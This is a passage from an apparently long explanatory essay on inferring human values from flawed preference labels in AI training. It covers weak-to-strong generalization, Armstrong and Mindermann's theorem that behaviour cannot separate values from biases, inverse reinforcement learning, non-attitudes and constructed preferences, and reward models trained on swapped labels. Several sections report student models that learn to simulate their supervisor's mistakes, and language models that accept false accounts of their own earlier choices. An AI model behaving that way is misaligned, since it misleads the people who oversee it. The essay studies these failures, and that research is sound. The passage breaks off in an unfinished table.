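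The student must be much stronger than its supervisor to copy it reliably. Demski compares this to emulators, the programs that run old video games on new computers, which need far more powerful hardware than the original consoles had. A commenter objected that the coin example is unfair because, under either of its hypotheses, the teacher expects all heads or all tails, never a mixture. Demski had already acknowledged that sampling flips separately was a drastic simplification.

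But with a large enough gap and enough labels, the student can represent the weak model and its mistakes, and training will push the student to mimic both. Demski doesn't say how large the gap must be. The student might also start mimicking its supervisor sooner if its pretraining text includes material from that supervisor. The same reasoning suggests that a misconception many people have written down is easier to copy than one person's private habit.

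Demski's remedy is to treat weak labels as limited evidence. An ordinary Bayesian update takes a label as certain, whereas a virtual-evidence update only shifts the odds, for example from 2:1 to 4:1. If every label counts at full strength, the student still learns to mimic the labeler, but more slowly, so Demski also proposes bounding the labels' total influence by making each new one count for less.

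In the refund example, suppose the first 14-day label counts in full, the second counts half as much, the third a quarter, and so on. The weights never add up to more than 2, so the labels can favour B by at most 9², or 81 to one. A student that began at a million to one against B would still favour A, however many labels it was given. But if it began with the same odds against the dislike of first names, the limit would stop it from learning that too, because the limit applies to the supervisor's values as well as its errors.

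Demski also admits that the post doesn't define how to measure a label's influence, and that its formal details are unfinished because of a deadline. Demski acknowledges that the patterns a student learns from weak labels may themselves be wrong, and doesn't expect the proposal to improve the prospects for superhuman performance or for situations unlike the training data.

### What could prevent the copying

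Demski's argument concerns unlimited labels, but real training data are finite. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth had described how this limit could help. The labels might be good enough to point a pretrained student toward human values, but too noisy for it to learn how people produced them.

The Bayesian example suggests roughly how wide that window might be. Suppose the student must also choose between "prefer the accurate reply" and "prefer the longer reply", which disagree on half of all pairs, and that it starts with odds of a million to one against accuracy. It then needs about 14 labels to find the right rule and 140 to learn the refund error. Anyone training on thousands of labels has passed that window for common errors, though perhaps not for rare ones. Wentworth thought the window might not exist, and gave this route a 10–20% chance of working even if the pretrained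 model had a simple representation of human values.

Stopping training early could have a similar effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a simple network learning from a weaker one. When data were plentiful, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make the student worse. To know when to stop, a trainer would again need some labels known to be correct.

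Some regular errors are also hard for a student to learn, even when they can be described briefly in English. Lang and colleagues tested a two-word film-review rule, and their student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews. But that student worked only from a summary of each review's meaning. A large language model reads the words themselves and could probably represent the rule easily.

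Other theoretical results also show students avoiding some of their teachers' errors and copying others. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can outperform a teacher that overfitted its own data, if the student's training penalises complicated fits more than the teacher's did. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a study of linear regression, found that a student copies its teacher's errors on the concepts it learns and greatly reduces them on the concepts it doesn't. Any student that has learned about refund periods therefore seems likely to copy the false refund rule.

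A student that has learned an error might still discount it when choosing replies. Hypothesis B separates what the supervisor wants (accurate replies) from what the supervisor believes about refunds. A student that has inferred B models the supervisor better than one that treats the errors as random, and it could use all of B to predict labels but only the part about what the supervisor wants to choose replies. Ordinary training rewards agreement with the labels, so it does not encourage the student to discount the error.

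Christiano, Cotra and Xu were fairly optimistic that trainers could change this, and saw labeling errors as less of an obstacle than the tie that remains when the labels are perfect. They suggested penalizing an answer only when a person is confident it is worse than an alternative. This could remove some of the late-shift labels if the supervisor would call both replies acceptable. It wouldn't help with refunds, because there the supervisor is confident and wrong. They also suggested training an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken. This would help with refunds because the critic could quote the policy.

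A third suggestion was to find the few labels that push the student toward simulating the labeler, and recheck or discard them. The researchers estimated that if 10,000 labels were enough to train an honest reporter, the training could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. People may reach that accuracy on simple questions about a diamond, but their ratings of chat replies are much less consistent. Discarding surprising labels could also remove evidence of real preferences, such as the supervisor's dislike of first names.

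## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

A student that could predict every label would still have to decide which ones to follow. Paul Christiano isolated this problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Suppose the student has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. This problem is "easy" only in the sense that the student has all the data and computing power it needs, and Christiano thought it was still wide open.

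A student can imitate the supervisor from the table alone. If it copies the supervisor's entries, it will prefer warm replies in the morning and brisk ones late in the day, and it will give the refund period as 14 days. Improving the student's model of the supervisor only brings the student closer to those choices, so a perfect model leads, in Christiano's words, "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

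To do better than the supervisor, the student needs a model of the supervisor's mistakes to determine which entries in the table to depart from. It treats the remaining entries as what the supervisor wants. Two students with the same perfect table but different error models could therefore pursue opposite goals, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

Researchers normally judge a machine learning model by its predictions, but the table already contains every correct prediction, so accuracy can't show which model of mistakes is right. The models of mistakes in use were simple, such as random choice with better actions more likely. Christiano thought they were good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain optimises doesn't help either, since the most principled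 answer may be reproductive success, which isn't what we mean by a person's values.

### Any values fit any choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a result that makes the difficulty precise. It models a person as a reward and a planner. The reward R represents what the person wants by assigning a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward into a policy, which lists what the person does in each situation. All of the person's skill and biases belong to the planner. A planner and a reward fit the policy π that the student observes if p(R) = π.

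For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Observing behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward unless the student assumes something about the planner.

Suppose the supervisor's whole policy is to choose the warm reply in the morning and the brisk one late in the day. At least five interpretations fit this policy perfectly.

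| Reading of the supervisor | Morning reward (warm, brisk) | Late reward (warm, brisk) | Planner | Replies that serve this reward (morning, late) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, careless late | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | Picks the better reply in the morning and the worse one late | Warm, warm |
| Unkind, careless in the morning | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | Picks the worse reply in the morning and the better one late | Brisk, brisk |
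| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Picks warm in the morning and brisk late, whatever the reward | Any |
| Perfectly rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always picks the better reply | Warm, brisk |
| Perfectly irrational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always picks the worse reply | Brisk, warm |

There are four ways to choose a tone for the two shifts, and each is ideal under some reading that fits.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, perfectly rational and perfectly irrational readings degenerate, because anyone can construct them from the policy π without learning anything about the person. They write the three readings as (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), respectively. p_π always outputs π, p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

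The kind and unkind readings are mirror images. For any planner p, define a reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so that it treats each reward as p would treat the opposite reward. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and every reading that fits has a partner that fits equally well and has the opposite values.

Even if we know how often the supervisor picks each reply, we can infer only the sum of the values v and the distortion d in the label formula. The supervisor's values favour the warm reply by 0.5, and the distortion shifts the total to +2 in the morning and −1 late. Another supervisor's values favour the brisk reply by 0.5, but the distortion favours the warm one by 2.5 in the morning and the brisk one by 0.5 late. The totals are again +2 and −1, so the two supervisors produce the same labels at the same rates.

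Factual errors raise the same problem. The supervisor who marks a 14-day refund limit as correct may want accurate replies but be wrong about the limit, or may know the real limit and want to cheat customers. A student that has read the refund policy can tell that the reply is false, but it can't tell from the label whether the supervisor would want a correction.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show how harmful this ignorance could be. Whatever the student does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible loss under some possible reward function. In the two-choice example, a student that always writes warm replies gets everything wrong if the supervisor is unkind. Tossing a coin for each reply limits the expected loss to half of the worst case, which is the best any strategy can guarantee.

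### Whether simplicity can decide

A natural objection is that some of these readings are absurd and a sensible student would prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this objection using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Adding one instruction, to run the planner on the reward, turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs add only a few lines to that program, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, one in the planner and one on the reward, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their opposite.

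This argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, one that can express operations like negation and finding a maximum in short programs, but researchers have no agreed definition of "reasonable". The problem remains if we count the program's running time as well as its length, or if we require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Requiring equal complexity would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but the student could still treat the supervisor as indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the others.

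Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reading people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. An acceptable planner would have to specify the exact strength of every bias. In one study of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The planner would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and a person can change their mind about it after hearing an argument, so the policy alone may not determine which choices are biased.

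The argument about simplicity is the weaker part of the case. An explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest account of complicated behaviour. If the supervisor's choices come from stable values and a few regular biases, the shortest program that produces those choices might contain those values and biases. The degenerate pairs would then have to include that program and add something to it, so the right reading would be simpler.

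But a simplicity prior might not favour the kind reading by much. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability. If the unkind reading needs three more bits than the kind one, the odds are eight to one in favour of the kind reading. They stay at eight to one however many labels the student sees, because both readings predict the same labels. The student then has about an 11% chance of pursuing the exact opposite of what the supervisor wants.

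### Speech, second thoughts and shared judgments

The theorem's policy covers everything a person would do, including what they would say, so the ambiguity remains even if we ask the supervisor about their values, as people usually can with one another. If the supervisor says, "I was tired, and the warm reply is better," this is an honest admission under the kind reading, but under the unkind reading it could be another mistake, like the morning labels.

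Adding other people's words to the data doesn't remove the difficulty. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that an algorithm could treat every psychology paper as just more human behaviour. It could predict what the paper would contain without believing it, as a voter might with a dishonest politician's speech.

Second thoughts are also behaviour. If the supervisor sees the morning and evening labels side by side and withdraws the brisk ones, the student has to assume the later decision is closer to the supervisor's values. Economists' rules for setting aside inconsistent choices rest on similar assumptions.

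Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative assumptions" to mean assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which nobody can deduce from observation alone. They connect their result to Hume's argument that facts about what is don't establish what ought to be. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree on when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, and hope that a few minimal ones would let an algorithm infer the rest from data.

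In the two-choice example, two assumptions are enough to single out one reading. The first is that the supervisor picks the better reply in the morning, which leaves only the kind and perfectly rational readings. The second is that the supervisor's values don't depend on the hour, which leaves only the kind reading. Both assumptions are plausible, but either could be wrong. A supervisor who slept badly might judge better late in the day, and one who believes late customers deserve brisk replies has values that depend on the hour.

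Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which an algorithm learns a lot from a few labeled examples. Developers might mark one case of anchoring as a bias and tell the algorithm that people are at least weakly rational. This could teach it what people mean by "preference" and "bias", and it could then start learning from everything people have written about them. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest. The case for correction rests on a similar hope, that labels only have to point a pretrained student to a concept it already has. Here the student would need the concepts of both a mistake and a considerate reply.

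In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. Anchoring, for example, is formally close to a matter of taste. An algorithm that learns to separate biases from preferences might then classify cases correctly when they are similar to its labeled examples and misclassify others, with each correction helping only a little. A more intelligent algorithm wouldn't fix this, because the categories would be poorly defined.

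The corrections could also bring in someone else's values. In the talk, Armstrong gave the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter removes something it shouldn't. The programmer patches what looks like a bug, but the patch reflects the programmer's own view of what counts as clickbait. This tends to work because people's values are similar. It would fail if the programmer treated the supervisor's dislike of replies that use first names as an error.

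A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone's values should be the same in both, but their biases often differ, as when people are less patient in their actions than in their stated views. Differences between actions and approval could therefore help identify the biases. The commenter expected this to reduce the number of labeled examples a student needs, but not to zero.

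Another way to separate values from mistakes is to look at the reasoning inside the person's head. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are better. She calls either way, but her reasoning differs. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. If she wants to flatter him, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. Someone who could read her reasoning as a computer program could tell which she wanted, provided that the variable named "chance of winning" represented that. A brain has no named variables, so an observer would first have to work out what each part represents.

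### Learning values and biases together

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, much as economists infer preferences from purchases. Most methods assume that people either act optimally or are "Boltzmann-rational", which means that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. With two replies and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Several researchers have replaced these assumptions with more realistic ones, and each time they had to add something that the behaviour didn't provide.

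Evans and colleagues used a model with a list of possible biases to infer that the agent probably preferred the café to the donut shop. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and delays are in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the agent takes $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. A naive agent doesn't foresee this reversal, so it takes a route past the donut shop and gives in, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

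The model infers values, false beliefs and impatience together. If a noodle shop is closed, for instance, an agent on the longer route might be avoiding donuts, or might be heading for noodles without knowing the shop is shut. The model assigns some probability to both explanations. To test the café inference, Evans and colleagues showed the same three outings to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café, compared with the model's 59% probability. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so it is unclear whether most people would agree. Using human judgment as the standard also builds in the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

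Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing biases by training a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption can't rule out a person who has the opposite reward and always chooses the worst action by that reward, so they added more in each of two versions of their method. One version received the true rewards for some tasks. The other assumed that the person was close to optimal, and first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner.

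They tested both on simulated people moving around small grids, some optimal and others impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. They scored a student by how much of the maximum reward it could earn by pursuing the reward it had inferred.

| How the method models the person | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choices | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational choices | 79.7% |
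| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped, but without the near-optimal start the method recovered almost nothing, as expected from the theorem. Using a neural network in place of an exact planner also lowered the reward earned, from 98% of the maximum to about 87% when the simulated person was optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

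A person's errors can be evidence of their preferences if the student has an accurate model of how the person errs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver whose preference for speed is unknown. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two other cars whatever that preference is. A short-sighted driver overtakes by going off the road if speed matters enough and otherwise merges, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals the preference.

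Random error can be informative in the same way. A supervisor who never slips picks the warm reply every time, whether they prefer it by 0.1 or by 2. With the usual random error, they pick it 52% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the student can infer the strength of the preference from how often they slip. If the student knows how much each shift adds or subtracts, it can also undo that distortion and recover the supervisor's true preference.

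But the student needs the right model of the errors. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the inferences could be worse than keeping the initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do much better. All of these people were simulated, partly because the researchers had no independent access to a real person's reward. Asking people for it would have required assumptions about how biases affect their answers, which is the same problem Christiano raised.

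### How wrong the model of mistakes can be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the model of a person still allow a method to learn the right reward, given unlimited data. A method that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour still identifies the best actions if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. The supervisor meets this condition in the morning but not late in the day, when they usually pick the brisk reply. If the Boltzmann method must rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best one, it can be wrong only about β.

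None of the standard methods can guarantee the right answer if they assume the wrong thing about how much the person discounts the future or what the person expects each action to lead to. If the student assumes the person sees the world accurately, a false belief causes the second kind of error. Skalse and Abate cautioned that they had required exactly the right answer, and that small errors in the model might do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a 2024 follow-up, found that a very wide class of models can't guarantee accurate inferences even when these errors are arbitrarily small.

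A method can work without a guarantee, and simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that a roughly correct model often does. But even a correct model may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that when people discount hyperbolically, as Evans and colleagues assumed, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

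*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases in people's attention from their behaviour, which requires a model of how attention affects planning. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead gathers new evidence by redirecting the person's attention. A robot first collects demonstrations without guidance, then draws the person's attention to features that those demonstrations left unclear and asks for more. The method accounts for the possibility that the person's attention to each feature differed between the two sets, so it doesn't treat an overlooked feature as one that the person doesn't care about.

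The shop could do something similar by asking the supervisor to compare the late replies again while thinking about tone. The student would have to assume that this request changes what the supervisor notices but not their values. If the supervisor had no view about tone until someone asked, the new labels would record an opinion that the request helped to create.

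## The case that some labels express no preference

The arguments so far all assume that the supervisor has a preference each time they label a pair. Suppose the supervisor at the shop has to compare "Hello, how can I help?" with "Hi, what can I do for you today?" They don't care which greeting customers get, but the screen has two buttons, so they press one. In the label formula, v is zero, so the label is the sign of d(x) + e.

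If d is also zero, each greeting wins half the time and a reward model correctly learns to score them equally. But if length adds 0.4 in favour of the longer greeting, that greeting wins 60% of the comparisons, and the student learns a preference for long greetings that the supervisor doesn't have.

### Answers from people with no opinion

Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when coin tosses would have produced 10 in 20. If everyone either had a fixed opinion or answered at random, then

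share with an opinion + ½ × (1 − share with an opinion) = 0.65

and only 30% had an opinion.

Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third about as well as their second answers did. If opinions had drifted between interviews, the second answer should have been the better predictor because it was more recent. A mixture of people with fixed opinions and people answering at random would produce this pattern. The mixture fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, on which fewer than one person in five had an opinion. It fitted other questions less well, and Converse thought a small group had really changed their minds on those. Bad wording doesn't fully explain the unstable answers, because people who had shown a particular interest in an issue gave much steadier answers to the same question about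 it.

A student can't recognise a non-attitude from a single label. Repeating the question helps, but someone who picks between two options at random still gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time.

### Preferences that depend on the question

People can also care about an outcome and still have no settled preference until someone asks. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 students chose between pairs of imaginary bets. One bet in each pair, the P bet, offered a high probability of a modest prize, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other, the $ bet, offered a lower probability of a bigger prize, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students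 named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

Someone with a stable preference should ask more for the bet they chose. But 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet.

| | Higher price on the P bet | Higher price on the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% (a) | 42.5% (b) |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% (c) | 45.9% (d) |

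Random slips can't explain this pattern. Suppose the P bet is truly preferred in a share p of cases, in both tasks, and the students misreport their preferences at random, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Whatever the error rates, the four shares must then satisfy

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, its value when p is one half. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either. On a four-point scale, students rated the strength of their preference for the P bet at 3.10 when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't.

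Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downward for the odds, but not far enough. On average, they priced the $ bets $3.56 above what the bets were worth and the P bets 7 cents below. When choosing, people have no such starting point, so the odds matter more.

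*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) recounts that the effect also appeared among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. Of those who chose the P bet in a typical pair, 87% put a higher price on the $ bet. In a study of road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the one that saved more lives.

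Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences while answering, particularly when options are important, complex or unfamiliar. He compares them to a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

This matters for AI training because some developers ask people to choose between two replies, while others ask them to score each reply. If the supervisor chooses the warm reply but scores the brisk one higher, a student trained on the choices and another trained on the scores could both learn perfectly from the same person and end up with opposite preferences.

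A reversal doesn't prove that there was no preference beforehand, because the supervisor might have a stable v and a distortion d that depends on the method. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the source of the reversals by also offering people a choice between each bet and a sum of cash. Nearly two thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the $ bet, meaning that people priced it above the amount of cash they would take instead. Slovic cautions that this doesn't mean choices reveal the true preference, even if it makes pricing look like the faulty method, since the comparison shows only that the two methods disagree.

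### Whether practice uncovers a preference

Economists had good reason to resist this conclusion, since their theories assume that people have preferences to reveal. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments to discredit the psychologists' result as it applied to economics. They listed 13 possible flaws in the earlier work, including that the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted even after they controlled for these flaws with measures such as real incentives.

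Plott later offered a different defence, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this view, people have coherent preferences but don't automatically know how to act on them. In an unfamiliar task, their choices reflect biases and confusion. With enough incentive and experience, they discover what they want and their choices become stable.

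Some market experiments support Plott. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But someone who loses money whenever their answers conflict will learn to make them agree, even if they started with no preference. A better test would be to train people in several ways. If they are discovering preferences, each person should end up with the same ranking whichever training they receive, whereas a constructed ranking could depend on the training.

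If Plott is right, the student should aim for the choices the supervisor would settle on after practice, and early labels are a noisy guide to them. If Slovic is right, the practice helps create the preference, so whoever designs it influences the result. People who label AI replies usually get little of the experience Plott has in mind, because they lose nothing by giving a bad rating and don't have to live with the reply.

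### Conflicting ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two datasets of human ratings used in AI research. The first, PRISM, contains people's scores for AI replies in conversations. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

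These figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The PluriHarms pairs came from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of these, one prompt really was more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 gaps were in the direction they expected, so many of those raters were probably noticing a real difference. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies as well as identical prompts. In the rest, the replies differed and so could deserve different scores.

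In 44 of those 65 pairs, the replies also came from the same model, so one person had given different scores to exactly the same thing. The researchers sorted these cases by their likely cause.

| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
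| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The second class exists because a rater can reasonably find a neutral answer balanced on one day and evasive on another. A measurement artifact comes from the rating process itself, for example when a rater doesn't read the reply.

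The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the 57% doesn't estimate how many labels are non-attitudes. The 25 cases are less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs, but this count leaves out people with no opinion who happened to give similar scores twice.

The classes also depend on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference that someone might have about the content. All 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk fell into this class, but the researchers used the nature of the content to help classify cases. The geocache answer is hard to classify because the rater may have preferred correct answers, as most people presumably do, and slipped once. In the label formula, that is a large e, not a missing v. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention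 checks. This makes carelessness less likely as a general explanation, but it doesn't show what happened in individual cases.

### Whether inconsistent raters change the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that non-attitudes also bias the signal, whereas purely random ones would mostly just weaken it. Their evidence is that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average rating was −0.65.

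The researchers measured inconsistency without repeating items. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm, since Li and colleagues had deliberately generated versions of the same request ranging from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones could therefore appear inconsistent, and the correlation may partly reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts.

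The paper also reports that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. According to its appendix, the calculation repeatedly draws five raters and counts a prompt as harmful if most of them score it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

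Even 11% would matter to a developer, but not every flip is a correction. Li and colleagues aimed for almost two thirds of their prompts to fall in the middle of the harm scale, so modestly changing the raters could flip many verdicts. They also found that raters' traits and experiences partly explain their disagreements. For example, those who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings. Removing raters could therefore remove real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

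### What missing a swap shows

Choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched your choice, might seem stronger evidence that people have no preference. In Wu's experiment, described earlier, participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had preferred an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

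A person who doesn't notice that their chosen answer was swapped for the other may still have preferred the one they chose. To notice the swap, they have to remember which text they picked, and they can forget that while still having the preference that made them pick it.

Wu sorted the justifications by which reply they described, with language models doing most of the sorting.

| What the justification did | Share of 200 swaps |
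|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Described the reply originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped reply | 21% |
| Was too vague to match either reply | 35.5% |

Among undetected swaps where the justification clearly matched one reply, 62% matched the original choice, which is hard to explain if these people had no preference. The 21% who justified the swapped reply may have had no preference, or may have had one and then looked for merits in whichever reply they were shown. The vague answers don't favour either explanation.

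Wu's tests of 15 language models also suggest that a chooser can miss a swap because it lacks access to its earlier reasons. Each model chose between two replies, and Wu then told it that it had preferred the other one. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 1.5% of cases when its written reasons were still in the conversation, but in 51.7% when it had given only a bare choice. The cause may be different when people miss swaps.

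In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people who unknowingly accepted a swapped choice between faces also carried the new preference into later choices. This fits Slovic's view, although people can change real preferences too. A more direct test would show participants the original pair again some days later, without a swap. If they choose the same reply as before well over half the time, at least some of them had a preference the first time.

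### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Failing to notice a swap doesn't make the original label wrong. In ordinary labeling, the platform records what the person clicked and nobody switches it afterwards. Choice blindness matters because people may not catch errors that enter the data later. Wu gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings with a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months. Correcting the bug changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

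Wu measured the damage from such errors by training reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. As more labels were swapped, accuracy on unaltered test comparisons barely fell, but the average margin by which the preferred reply outscored the other shrank quickly. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the margin for a small model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one.

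The Bradley-Terry formula explains why accuracy and margin can come apart. Suppose one reply should lead by 2, so that it wins 88% of comparisons. Swapping 20% of the labels reduces its share of wins to

0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 ≈ 0.73

which corresponds to a lead of about 1. The better reply still comes first, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but the model is now much less sure.

| Labels swapped at random | Lead that fits the labels, if the true lead is 2 | Fall in the small model's accuracy |
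|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.6 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points, to chance |

Non-attitudes can also shrink the margin. A label chosen by coin toss is wrong half the time, so if 40% of labels were coin tosses, the margin would shrink as much as if someone had swapped 20% of all labels. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the smaller margin.

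A reward model trained on random labels still scores some kinds of replies higher than others. When Wu swapped half of the labels, they contained no information about which reply was better, but the model's scores still tended to rise with the length of the reply (rank correlation 0.39). Wu then used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each prompt. The picks of the model trained on half-swapped labels were no better than random replies, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. But the half-swapped model's scores for its own picks kept rising as the number of replies increased, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

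Swapping labels did the most damage when the pairs were close calls. Wu swapped 30% of labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest, the close calls. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, and the small model ranked 23% of pairs differently from a model trained on clean labels. Swapping the close calls nearly destroyed the signal, and the small model ranked 40% of pairs differently, close to the 44% when half of all labels were swapped at random. Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns.

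People also seem most likely to have weak or constructed preferences on close calls. Wu found that language models accepted a false account of their choice more often when their preference had been weak, but didn't report the same comparison for people. The swapping experiment also mislabels more of the closest pairs than real labeling would, because it reversed every label on them. People with no preference would get about half of those pairs right by chance, unless something like length swayed them in the same direction.

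### What to do with each label

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct preferences, and fixing the rating task where it causes confusion. In the shop, these steps could be combined with the student's factual knowledge.

| The supervisor's label | What repeated questions reveal | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
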